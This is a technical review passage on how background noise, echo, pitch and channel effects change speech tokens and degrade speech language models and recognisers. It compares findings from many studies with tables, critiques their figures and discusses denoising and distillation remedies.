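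With stacked codebooks, the share of tokens that changed rose as more codebooks were counted. For SpeechTokenizer, it was 26.7% with one codebook, 45.4% with three and 62.1% with eight. If these figures are averages over the codebooks, about 55% of tokens changed in the second and third codebooks and about 72% in the last five. This is consistent with a shift that grows as it passes from one codebook to the next.

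Codebook size explains less of the difference between tokenizers. GLM-4-Voice has two and a half times as many entries as CosyVoice2 but changed fewer tokens, and R-Spin has four times as many as HuBERT's k-means but also changed fewer. These tokenizers also differ in training, encoder and frame rate, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. The two S3 versions both have 4,096 entries, which makes them a cleaner comparison for frame rate. The version with 50 tokens a second changed 33.1% of its tokens and the version with 25 changed 26.2%, perhaps because a token that covers more audio averages out more of the noise.

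Frame rate also affects how to read the percentages. At 50 tokens a second, HuBERT's 20.2% is about ten edits a second. GLM-4-Voice's 31.1% is about four, because it has only 12.5 tokens a second. But each GLM-4-Voice token covers 80 milliseconds of speech, nearly as long as a whole speech sound, so fewer edits don't mean less damage.

### Echo, tempo and pitch

*DC-Spin* measured several distortions that Song and colleagues left out. It also varied the number of k-means clusters while keeping the same HuBERT encoder, which isolates the effect of codebook size. The pitch shift was always a major third, which raises or lowers every frequency by about a quarter. The two codecs at the bottom of the table below have 1,024 entries per codebook.

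| Tokenizer | Noise | Time stretch | Reverberation | Pitch shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 50 clusters | 29.7% | 39.6% | 28.3% | 44.3% |
| HuBERT, 100 clusters | 31.4% | 42.0% | 30.4% | 48.7% |
| HuBERT, 200 clusters | 33.3% | 45.6% | 32.9% | 53.1% |
| HuBERT, 500 clusters | 36.5% | 50.6% | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 57.1% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 80.7% |
| EnCodec | 82.2% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 97.3% |

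(These are the figures from the paper's appendix. A shorter table in its main text has the 500-cluster numbers in a different column order, which would break the pattern across cluster counts.)

Token change rises with the number of clusters in every column, but slowly. Going from 50 to 500 clusters produced a relative increase of 23% for noise and 41% for reverberation. In the one-dimensional example, doubling the number of centroids doubled the flips. Encoder vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and in many dimensions the spacing between centroids shrinks much more slowly as their number grows. If the features varied along ten independent directions, ten times as many centroids would shrink the spacing between neighbours by a factor of 10^(1/10), or 1.26, which is about the size of the measured rise.

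Reverberation changed the k-means tokenizers' tokens about as much as noise did. It changed SpeechTokenizer's tokens less than noise did, and EnCodec's slightly more. The table gives no SNR or reverberation length, so it can't show whether reverberation generally changes tokens more than noise does.

*BEST-STD2.0* (2025), which presents a tokenizer for finding spoken words in recordings, compared 5,000 pairs of recordings in which two people say the same term. It measured the Jaccard similarity of each pair's tokens, which is the number of distinct tokens the two recordings share divided by the number that appear in either. Tokens from k-means became sharply less similar below 5 dB and in strong reverberation. This test is closer to real use than UED because the two recordings differ in speaker as well as in noise.

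The high figures for time stretching may partly reflect how edits are counted. A slower recording has more frames, so unless the experimenter merges repeated tokens, some edits are unavoidable even if every sound keeps its token.

Pitch shifting caused the most change for every tokenizer, even though it adds no noise and leaves the words intact. HuBERT's tokens evidently depend on the speaker's voice as well as the speech sound. Nguyen and colleagues also found this dependence when their classifier recognised speakers from tokens. The researchers suggest that a shift of a major third makes high-pitched voices sound unnatural, so part of the effect may arise because the encoders were never trained on such speech.

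*DC-Spin* reports a UED of 36.5% for HuBERT with 500 clusters in noise, well above the highest value Song and colleagues report for the same kind of tokenizer, 26.4%. For SpeechTokenizer's first codebook, the UED is 57.1% in *DC-Spin* and at most 37.4% in Song and colleagues' study. Both studies find that HuBERT's tokens change less than SpeechTokenizer's, but the values depend on the noise, the recordings and perhaps whether repeated tokens are merged, so UEDs are only comparable within the same experiment.

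### Codec tokens when noise is as loud as speech

Park and colleagues tested far harsher conditions, adding noise at 0 dB to about ten hours of speech from each of three collections. They made one version with white noise and another with recordings from an office meeting, a cafeteria, a restaurant, a bus and a metro. They ran the same noisy files through 13 codecs and tokenizers. For those with stacked codebooks, they examined the first codebook.

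Among the twelve codecs that can turn tokens back into sound, the average share of tokens that changed ranged from 66% to 100%. The codecs whose tokens changed most in white noise also tended to have the most changes in everyday noise, with a rank correlation of 0.81. So a codec's stability relative to the others seems fairly consistent across the two types of noise.

Noise also changed the overall pattern of the tokens. In codecs with stacked codebooks, white noise usually made the same token repeat more often and the next token easier to predict. Park and colleagues call this collapse and found it in 14 of 21 combinations of codec and speech collection. Everyday noise usually caused the opposite pattern, explosion, which they found in 13 of 21.

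Their entropy figures show how severe a collapse can be. Entropy measures how unpredictable the tokens are, in bits, and 2 raised to the entropy gives the effective vocabulary, the number of equally common tokens that would be just as unpredictable. In clean speech, SpeechTokenizer's first codebook has an effective vocabulary of 654 out of 1,024 entries. White noise lowered the entropy by 4.14 bits, which reduces the effective vocabulary to 654 ÷ 2^4.14, or about 37. That is too few to keep speech sounds and their variants well apart, and a downstream language model can only guess which of the merged sounds was spoken.

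S3 Tokenizer, the only tokenizer in the study designed only to capture meaning, lost just 0.47 bits in white noise and gained 0.15 bits in everyday noise. Codecs with one large codebook did not collapse either, but white noise cut the share of the codebook they used by 57 percentage points on average.

Park and colleagues also compared how often each token occurs in clean and in noisy speech. Write P for the clean frequencies, Q for the noisy ones and M for their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

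JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. JSD is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when clean and noisy speech have no tokens in common. In everyday noise, codecs with a higher divergence produced less natural sound when they rebuilt the speech (a correlation of −0.76 with an automatic rating of naturalness). But the divergence had practically no relation to the share of changed tokens, at −0.03. In white noise that correlation was negative, at −0.56.

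A tokenizer can therefore use its codebook in nearly normal proportions while giving the wrong token for most frames, just as shuffling the words of a text leaves their frequencies unchanged. Monitoring only token frequencies in a running system would miss these errors. However, the correlations come from only twelve codecs, and because nearly all tokens changed, there was little variation to explain.

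Song and colleagues' table covers 16 dB and above, and Park and colleagues' covers only 0 dB. No one has tested the levels in between in the same way, though speech in a car or a busy café often falls there.

### Does a codec lose the words when its tokens change?

A codec is designed to reproduce the recording, including the noise. If a fan is running in the background, a faithful codec must encode the fan too, so its tokens differ from those for the clean speech. A codec's high UED is therefore partly by design, and Song and colleagues note that noise invariance makes less sense for tokenizers built to reconstruct sound.

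For codecs, how much of the speech the tokens still contain matters more than how much the tokens change. In *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, Tseng and Harwath (2025) added background noise, white noise or reverberation to clean recordings, encoded them with five codecs, decoded them back to sound, and transcribed the result with Whisper. They also transcribed the noisy recordings directly, so that they could attribute any extra errors to the codec. They used two other programs to check whether the speaker's identity and emotion had survived.

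The DAC codec, at its highest bitrate, added the fewest errors across all three kinds of degradation. EnCodec and FreqCodec came fairly close, while SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec added many more errors. Even DAC distorted the words when background noise was loud, and it distorted the speaker's identity and emotional tone in echoing rooms.

Bitrate accounts for some of these differences. SpeechTokenizer runs at 4,000 bits a second (50 frames a second, 8 codebooks and 10 bits per token), while DAC and EnCodec ran at up to 24,000. When Tseng and Harwath limited DAC and EnCodec to 3,000 bits a second, EnCodec kept more of the speech in most conditions. Training data may matter too, since DAC and EnCodec were trained on music and other sounds as well as speech, whereas SpeechTokenizer was trained only on audiobooks. But FreqCodec was also trained only on speech, and it performed well at up to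 16,000 bits a second.

Adding codebooks raises the share of tokens that noise changes and also preserves more of the words in noisy speech. The extra codebooks carry useful detail, but it is hard for a language model to learn because the same word gets different tokens each time the background changes.

Tseng and Harwath also compared each codec's output for speech mixed with noise to the sum of its outputs for the speech and the noise separately. The two were closer at higher bitrates, and DAC, the most robust codec, did well on this test. This suggests that part of the damage from noise comes from changes in how the codec represents the speech itself.

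### Phone lines, microphones and compression

Much less is known about channel distortion. Song and colleagues tested only one kind, bit crushing, and Park and colleagues list channel effects and reverberation among the conditions they did not test.

Telephone speech is the most obvious gap. *Bandwidth Extension of Narrowband Speech for Low Bit-Rate Wideband Coding* (Valin and Lefebvre, 2016) attributes the narrow band of telephone speech partly to its sampling rate of 8,000 samples a second, whereas most speech encoders expect 16,000. Software can resample the call to that rate, but it can't restore the missing frequencies, so the upper half of the range the encoder expects stays empty. Tokens for "s" and "f" should be affected most.

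The closest thing to a test comes from speech synthesis. *Continuous Speech Tokenizer in Text To Speech* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared a discrete tokenizer with one that outputs continuous vectors, and estimated how much of the signal each preserved at each frequency.

| | 2,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz | 8,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokenizer | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Continuous tokenizer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

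They then changed the sampling rate and the length of the analysis window together, partly with low-bandwidth recordings in mind. The continuous version kept more of the signal, especially with longer windows, but they published these results only as a graph. The test measures how well the sound is preserved, not how many tokens change or how many words a language model gets wrong. It is also weak evidence about phone calls, because the two versions were nearly equal at 2,000 Hz and the continuous version's large advantage was at 8,000 Hz, a frequency that phone calls don't carry.

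Changes in volume seem to be less of a problem, at least for some tokenizers. In *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis*, An, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 recordings and compared the tokens before and after. CosyVoice2's tokens hardly responded to changes in loudness and were the least sensitive overall, while tokenizers built to reconstruct sound reacted more. An and colleagues consider this a drawback because they wanted to use the tokens to control loudness in synthetic speech, but it is an advantage for recognising words over a quiet microphone. Among the codecs Tseng and Harwath tested, DAC and FreqCodec responded evenly to changes in volume, while the others distorted the sound at extreme levels.

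None of these studies reports how many tokens change over a telephone connection, after lossy compression like that used in mobile networks, or when an internet call loses packets. Lost packets could be worse than a steady distortion, since a short gap may disturb tokens on both sides of it, but this is an untested guess.

### What does a changed token cost?

Unit edit distance counts every token change equally, but many changes may be harmless because different tokens can represent the same speech sound. English has about 40 speech sounds, so 500 clusters give about a dozen tokens per sound on average, and CosyVoice2's 6,561 tokens give about 160.

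Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, matched k-means tokens to the speech sounds in transcribed recordings. They found that most tokens belonged mainly to one sound and that similar vowels tended to share tokens. Doubling the number of clusters from 125 to 250 gave each sound a more specific group of tokens without scattering the groups.

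They also measured the effect of noise on a language model directly. They continued training SmolLM, a small text model with 135 million parameters, on audiobook speech encoded as WavLM tokens from 500 clusters. They then computed its loss on test recordings, which is the average negative log-probability it gave to each next token. Each of their four sets of clusters came from a different speech collection.

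| Source of the clusters | Loss on clean speech | Rise with noise at 15–20 dB | Rise with noise at 5–10 dB | Rise with pitch shift up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriHeavy | 2.62 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| GigaSpeech | 3.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| People's Speech | 2.74 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| CommonVoice | 2.85 | +0.24 | +0.00 | +0.26 |

With the LibriHeavy clusters, which gave the lowest loss, the loss rose from 2.62 to at most 2.70. This is equivalent to choosing among at most about 14.9 equally likely tokens instead of 13.7, a tiny change compared with the edit distances above.

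Labrak and colleagues label noise at 15 to 20 dB SNR "high-intensity" and noise at 5 to 10 dB "low-intensity". A higher SNR means weaker noise, so the labels are reversed for these ranges. If the ranges are right, the loss was slightly higher in the weaker noise than in the stronger noise.

The loss measures how predictable the noisy token sequence is, and nobody compared that sequence with the clean one, so the low loss does not show that the model understood the noisy speech. Tokens that fluently spell out the wrong word would also have a low loss. A run of one repeated token would have an even lower loss because it is easy to predict.

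Labrak and colleagues conclude that clusters built from noisier collections, such as GigaSpeech and CommonVoice, did not make the model more robust. The table supports this only weakly. The loss with GigaSpeech clusters was always higher than with LibriHeavy clusters, but it rose by at most 0.04 with degraded audio, compared with 0.08 for LibriHeavy. Two of the CommonVoice losses, 3.090 in the weaker noise and 3.111 under pitch shift, match GigaSpeech's to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The largest increase in the study, 0.26, depends on one of those two figures.

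*DC-Spin* adapts tokenizers for live speech by tokenizing the first second of a recording, then tokenizing the longer recording again each time another 0.4 seconds arrives. Each time, it drops the last few tokens, which have too little sound after them to be reliable, and uses the ones just before. Compared with tokenizing the full recording at once, this changed 11.8% of the tokens from a 500-cluster HuBERT tokenizer, even without noise, because the encoder lacked the later part of the recording as context.

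Live tokenization hardly affected a language model trained on the ordinary tokens. The model's accuracy at picking the sensible ending to a short spoken story fell from 63.2% to 62.8%. When a synthesiser turned the tokens back into speech, a recogniser's word error rate rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. With longer first chunks, live tokenization sometimes beat the ordinary method on the story test, and the researchers suspect that language models tolerate some changed tokens. However, guessing gives 50% on the story test, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

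Noise that changes more tokens tends to make language models get more words wrong, though the correlation is loose. Song and colleagues trained a separate copy of the language model Qwen2.5-3B on tokens from each of several tokenizers, then tested the copies on CHiME-4, a collection of speech from noisy public places. The copies had performed about equally well on clean speech.

| Tokenizer | Average UED in mild noise | WER, real recordings | WER, simulated noise |
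|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 31.1% | 51.1% | 43.1% |
| CosyVoice (S3 Tokenizer) | 26.2% or 33.1%, depending on frame rate | 54.6% | 47.7% |
| CosyVoice2 | 38.7% | 59.8% | 55.0% |

CosyVoice2's tokens changed most, and the model that used them made the most errors. The model that used GLM-4-Voice's tokens made the fewest errors, although tokens from the 25-token version of S3 Tokenizer changed less often. Every model got about half the words wrong, which is poor for speech that human listeners can mostly follow.

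These three tokenizers also have different encoders, and noise shifts an encoder's vectors before the quantiser turns them into tokens. Some of the errors would presumably remain if the language model received those vectors directly, so the comparison can't show how many errors come from quantisation.

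## How well do models fed continuous features cope with noise and echo?

A model that receives an encoder's vectors directly has no tokens for noise to flip, but noise still moves the vectors. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, measured the movement inside MiniCPM-o 2.6, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio-2-mini, three models that pass encoder features to the language model through an adapter. They mixed noise into recordings at seven levels and compared each model's internal representation of the noisy recording with its representation of the clean one. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the values for recordings of speech:

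| SNR | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Step-Audio-2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 20 dB | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 dB | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 5 dB | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0 dB | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| −5 dB | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| −10 dB | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the noise has a thousandth of the speech's power, and the representations had already shifted slightly. They shifted further with each increase in noise, without a sudden jump. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions also changed gradually, though more steeply below about 10 dB. At −10 dB, the three models still gave the same answer as for clean audio on 73% to 80% of the questions about speech.

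### From gradual drift to sudden failure

The size of the change in the features does not by itself determine how the output changes. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, added non-speech sounds to recordings and ran them through eight encoders, including versions of HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. They trained small networks on top of each encoder for four tasks, including transcription, using only clean audio. When the added sound lasted the whole recording, sounds that changed the features more also tended to harm performance more, with an average rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.88.

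The same sounds usually changed the features more but hurt recognition less when they were placed only in the pauses than when they were placed only over the words. At 20 dB, fairly continuous sounds raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses.

Kovalev and Manocha suggest a geometric reason, which they did not test. If a network computes a score from the feature vector e as w·e + b, where w is a list of learned weights, then noise that moves e to e′ changes the score by w·(e′ − e). With w = (1, 0), a large movement of (0, 5) does not change the score, while a small movement of (−0.3, 0) lowers it by 0.3. As with token boundaries, the direction of the movement matters as well as its size.

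A smooth change in scores can still produce an abrupt change in the text. A language model writes one word or word piece at a time. It scores every entry in its vocabulary and, in the simplest case, outputs the highest-scoring one. Suppose a speaker asks to turn the lights off, and in clean speech "off" scores 2 points more than "on". If each extra step of noise reduces that lead by half a point, the probability of "off" against "on" falls from 88% to 82%, 73%, 62% and then 50%. The transcript stays correct until the lead disappears, and one more step of noise changes "off" to "on".

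A model fed continuous features also has decision boundaries, but it applies them when it chooses a word, after combining evidence from the whole sentence. A quantiser applies its boundaries to each frame before the language model receives any input.

Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. When the audio gives little evidence, the next word depends mostly on the words already written, and a repeated word makes another repetition more likely. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) shows how much this repetition depends on the part of the system that writes the text. With 30% of the audio masked, the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in repetition loops. Wav2Vec2, a recogniser run without a language model, also inserted words, but fewer than 2% of them were in loops.

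Among the newer systems that transcribe with a large language model, Granite-Speech compresses the audio heavily before the language model receives it, and loops accounted for 49% to 57% of its insertions. Loops accounted for under 4% of insertions from a Qwen3 model that compresses the audio much less. The two systems surely differ in other ways, so this only suggests a link between compression and looping.

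A decoder can also write words when nobody spoke. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the original Whisper produced text for 47% of speech-free clips, averaged over three collections of everyday sounds. Whisper has a setting that suppresses output when it detects no speech, but making it stricter only lowered the figure to 46%. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier can tell speech from non-speech using the activations inside Whisper's decoder, so the decoder has the information even though it writes confident transcripts for both.

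### Sound scenes in RSA-Bench

The largest test of these failures in speech language models comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*. They built four scenes out of recorded sounds:

- Pasture has cows, dogs, hens and sheep.
- Extreme Weather has rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes.
- Classroom has a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking.
- Outdoors has children playing, birdsong, streams and footsteps on grass.

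*RSA-Bench* added one to four sounds from a scene to each test recording. The researchers repeated or cut each sound to match the length of the speech and, according to their formula, scaled it to the same average power as the speech. One sound then gives an SNR of 0 dB. The powers of unrelated sounds add, so N sounds give −10 log₁₀ N dB, which is −3 dB for two, −4.8 dB for three and −6 dB for four. These levels are uncertain, though, because the paper also sets the scaling factor to 1, which would leave every sound at its original volume.

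Nine of the eleven models take continuous features from an encoder: Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN, SeaLLMs-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal, MERaLiON, Step-Audio-2-mini, MiniCPM-o 2.6, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. The other two are Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which Alibaba offers only as an online service, and GPT-4o-Audio, for which OpenAI has not published how sound is represented. No model in the test is known to take discrete tokens, so the test measures how models fail with continuous features but can't show whether discrete tokens work better or worse.

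The six tasks were transcribing audiobooks, spoken arithmetic, following spoken instructions, answering questions about spoken passages, and recognising the speaker's gender and emotion. These results are for the Outdoors scene, in percent:

| Model and task | Clean | 1 source | 2 sources | 3 sources | 4 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, WER | 1.7 | 5.7 | 48.4 | 259.6 | 557.2 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, WER | 3.9 | 7.6 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 66.7 |
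| GPT-4o-Audio, WER | 50.0 | 64.7 | 87.0 | 107.3 | 118.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, arithmetic | 91 | 63 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, arithmetic | 75 | 47 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Omni, instructions | 82.6 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 41.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, passage questions | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, speaker's gender | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 88.9 |

The first source cost Qwen3-Omni 4 points of WER. The second cost another 43, although it should lower the SNR by only 3 dB.

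A WER of 557% means that the model wrote several times more words than the speaker said. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found two patterns behind such figures. In one, the model comments on the speech instead of transcribing it. For the seven words "Why fades the lotus of the water", a model replied that the lotus fades "because it is a metaphor" for life's fleeting beauty. The reply drops two spoken words and adds fourteen, making 16 errors for 7 words, or 229%. In the other pattern, the model keeps repeating a word. One transcript begins correctly with "The modern organization of industry works" and then repeats "works" until it stops.

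If a model loops for 1,000 words on a tenth of the recordings, and each of those contains 20 spoken words, they alone add 500 percentage points to its average WER. The loops also hide how much a model can still pick up. With three sources, Qwen3-Omni had the second-worst WER of the eleven models but the best arithmetic score.

Some of the WERs on clean speech look wrong. GPT-4o-Audio has a WER of 50% on clean audiobooks, Qwen-Omni-Turbo 23.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni 23.3%, while most of the others are between 2% and 6%. But GPT-4o-Audio has the highest arithmetic score on clean speech, 93%, which it could not have reached if it had misheard half the words. These three models probably added remarks to their transcripts or formatted them differently from the reference, which would also inflate their WERs in noise.

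Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that noise damages reasoning far more than perception, but in their own tests Qwen3-Omni lost only 7 points on answering questions about a passage, which also takes reasoning. The tasks differ more clearly in how much they depend on each word. In the arithmetic problem "what's 33.4 minus 32.56?", one misheard digit makes the answer wrong. One of the passage questions asks whose English Bible translation the Luther Bible influenced, which a language model may know without hearing the passage. The arithmetic scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about a hundred problems, so gaps of a few points between models could be due to chance.

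### Why the scenes differ so much

With three sources in each scene, Qwen3-Omni's results ranged from nearly normal to useless.

| Scene | WER | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 4.8% | 72% |
| Pasture | 10.6% | 44% |
| Extreme Weather | 43.2% | 29% |
| Outdoors | 259.6% | 18% |

Typing, coughs and a ticking clock leave gaps in which the speech is audible, while rain covers the speech throughout. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the Outdoors result to the children's voices, which resemble the speech a model should transcribe. That is plausible, but the scene also contains flowing water, and they did not test the sounds separately.

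Qwen3-Omni coped much better in another experiment at similar or lower SNRs. *Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mixed speech with non-speech sounds and measured a WER of 3.6% at 0 dB, 7.0% at −5 dB and 20.4% at −10 dB. Both the sounds and the instruction differed from those in *RSA-Bench*. The model was told to transcribe "without any further explanation", whereas the example prompts in *RSA-Bench* only ask for a transcript. A stricter prompt may prevent some of the chatty replies, though nobody has run both prompts on the same recordings.

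### Echo and distance

Neither experiment included echo. The best recent evidence on echo comes mainly from speech recognisers. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) tested 24 public systems, including a few speech language models such as Granite-Speech. They recorded 15 people reading English sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the speech would sound in 14 furnished rooms, with up to two noise sources and the hiss of a cheap microphone. They keep the recordings private so developers can't train on them.

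The researchers measured SNR only while someone was speaking, after adding the room's echo. The table gives the WER of the 15 leading systems.

| Condition | Average | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

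Systems with word error rates (WER) within 2 points of each other close to the microphone were almost 30 points apart in the noisiest rooms, so a test on clean speech is almost no help in choosing one for a smart speaker. Compressed versions of Whisper fell furthest behind, while the large speech language models and the better-trained recognisers lost accuracy more slowly. The two smallest Whisper models had WERs of 117% and 137% because they invented sentences during noise. When the speaker walked around, the average WER rose by another 1.3 to 2.7 points.

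Echo and noise together seem to do far more harm than noise alone. Without echo, Audio Flamingo 3, one of the speech language models that Yin and colleagues tested, got 3.3% of words wrong at 5 dB and 4.7% at 0 dB. With echo, the best system in *FFASR* got 28.4% wrong over roughly the same range. The two results come from different systems and recordings. In addition, 13 of the 15 speakers in *FFASR* were not native English speakers, but the low error rates close to the microphone suggest that accents explain little of the gap.

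To check whether simulation had exaggerated the echo, Saini and colleagues also compared simulated and measured echoes for one office with bare brick walls, with furniture, and with sound-absorbing panels. The average WER was 27.7% with simulated echoes and 29.0% with measured ones. This gives no sign that the simulated rooms were too harsh, though the check covered only one office.

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) tested how echo, without added noise, affects five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 audiobook recordings. Echo raised the word error rate by 15.5, 11.4, 7.4, 5.9 and 2.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Whisper is a speech recogniser, but many speech language models take their continuous features from its encoder, so a larger encoder may help them cope with echo too.

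The absolute word error rates in *Whisper-RIR-Mega* can't be right, however. Whisper-medium gets 30% of words wrong on clean audiobooks but only 1.9% of characters. A word and the space after it average five or six characters, so a 1.9% character error rate should affect roughly one word in ten at most. A scoring fault probably inflates every WER and may affect the penalties too. Measured in characters, the penalty is smallest for Whisper-medium, at 0.5 points, and rises to 1.4 for the largest model.

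### Removing the noise first

An obvious remedy is to clean the recording before it reaches the model. In *RSA-Bench*, four standard denoising programs made transcription worse at every noise level. These are the WERs of Qwen2-Audio in the Classroom scene:

| Input | 1 source | 2 sources | 3 sources | 4 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 4.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Audio-Denoising | 5.6% | 10.9% | 18.7% | 30.6% |
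| DeepFilterNet | 7.7% | 14.0% | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| RNNoise | 7.7% | 15.1% | 24.6% | 36.5% |
| noisereduce | 12.9% | 24.2% | 38.6% | 55.7% |

Classroom is the mildest scene, where a denoiser has the least to gain. But Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) found the same in *When De-noising Hurts*, using a different denoiser, MetricGAN+, and 500 recordings of mock medical consultations. Denoising raised the error rate of all four systems they tested in all ten conditions, by 1.1 to 46.6 points. One of the systems, Parrotlet-a, feeds a Whisper encoder's features into a language model. With background noise at 10 dB, denoising raised its error rate from 4.2% to 9.2%. Even on the original recordings, with no noise added, denoising raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

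Developers design most denoisers for human listeners, who don't mind losing a little speech along with the noise. A speech encoder may not have been trained on audio altered in this way, whereas Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio included plenty of ordinary noise. The measurements in *SEE* support this account. For speech at 0 dB, the similarity between MiniCPM-o's representations of the clean and noisy recordings was 0.70. Denoising the noisy recordings lowered the similarity to between 0.44 and 0.63, depending on the program.

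*Focus Then Listen* (FTL) appears to contradict all this, because its enhancer lowered the WER of all three speech language models that Yin and colleagues tested. A separation network splits the recording into speech and everything else. A text-only language model, the router, then determines from the user's instruction whether the task needs the speech, the other sounds or both. If it needs the speech, FTL mixes the separated speech and the original recording in equal parts and passes the result to the speech language model.

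Making separated speech half of the mix made a large difference. The table shows the word error rate (WER) at −10 dB for different shares of separated speech.

| Share of separated speech | Audio Flamingo 3 | Fun-Audio-Chat | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recording) | 27.5% | 31.7% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 30.8% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 25.4% | 28.4% | 18.6% |
| 90% | 31.2% | 35.6% | 23.8% |
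| 100% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 29.1% |

When the model received only the separated speech, its errors rose by 9 to 13 points. This is consistent with the results of *RSA-Bench*, which replaced the recording with the denoised version. FTL, by contrast, keeps half of the original recording.

Averaging the noisy recording with the separator's output can work better than using either alone because it halves both the noise and the separator's error. Write the recording as s + n, speech plus noise, and suppose the separator removes all the noise but adds an error a, giving s + a. The average is s + n/2 + a/2. Halving the noise's amplitude quarters its power, which raises the SNR by 6 dB, so if the separator's error were zero, a −10 dB recording would become a −4 dB one. Audio Flamingo 3 had a WER of 10.5% at −5 dB without a separator, so a perfect separator should have cut its WER at −10 dB from 27.5%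 to about 10%. The real separator cut it only to 25.4%, which means that leftover noise and the separator's own errors cancelled most of the possible gain.

Yin and colleagues traced one such error, in a recording at 5 dB, to their separator, which had removed a band of low frequencies that carries the pitch of the voice. Audio Flamingo 3 got a few words wrong in the separated version, but mixing the original back in restored the band, and the transcript then had no errors. A competing separator that scored slightly lower on separation quality gave better transcripts in the same system, with a WER of 23.8% at −10 dB.

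FTL helped little in milder noise. At 10 dB, it reduced Audio Flamingo 3's WER from 2.71% to 2.66%. On 130 questions that required reasoning about speech, the enhanced and ordinary versions of Qwen3-Omni differed by one or two answers. FTL helped more when the task concerned the background sounds and speech was the interference.

The number of errors a recogniser makes without denoising may also explain some of the disagreement over whether denoising helps. *Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that denoising helped on recordings where the recogniser made many errors and hurt where it made few. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites an earlier denoiser that cut errors on CHiME-4 by more than 30%. Gains like that were easier to achieve when recognisers were trained mostly on clean speech.

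Zhang, Tian and colleagues tried removing noise from the features. Their method, SEEN, uses recordings of pure noise to find directions in the encoder's activations that respond to noise but barely to speech, then subtracts what lies along them. This can remove what the noise added, but it can't restore a consonant that the noise covered. At −10 dB, SEEN raised the share of unchanged answers to speech questions by less than one point for each of the three models.

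### Teaching a model with its own clean answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EchoDistill*, changed the model rather than the sound. They made two copies of the same speech language model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that they train. The student receives a noisy recording and writes several candidate answers. The teacher receives the clean version of the recording and, at each position in the student's answer, computes its own probabilities for the next word. Training pushes the student's probabilities q′ toward the teacher's q by reducing

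D = average over the answer of KL(q‖q′)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. A second training signal rewards correct answers, with a bonus of up to a fixed size that grows as D shrinks. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the student gains nothing extra from agreeing with a teacher that is itself mistaken. After training, only the student remains, and it runs as fast as the original model.

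On 3,600 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds at −10 dB, the method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9%, while ordinary training on noisy recordings raised it to 60.3%. The method also raised the model's accuracy on clean audio, from 76.6% to 77.6%. The average gains for the other two models were much smaller, at 0.2 points for Step-Audio-2-mini and 0.9 for MiniCPM-o. On questions about speech alone, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 2.1 points and Step-Audio-2-mini lost 0.1.

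A control experiment makes these gains harder to interpret. On 1,200 of the questions, Luo and colleagues replaced the noisy recording with silence.

| Qwen2.5-Omni | Noisy recording at −10 dB | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| After training | 63.3% | 59.3% |

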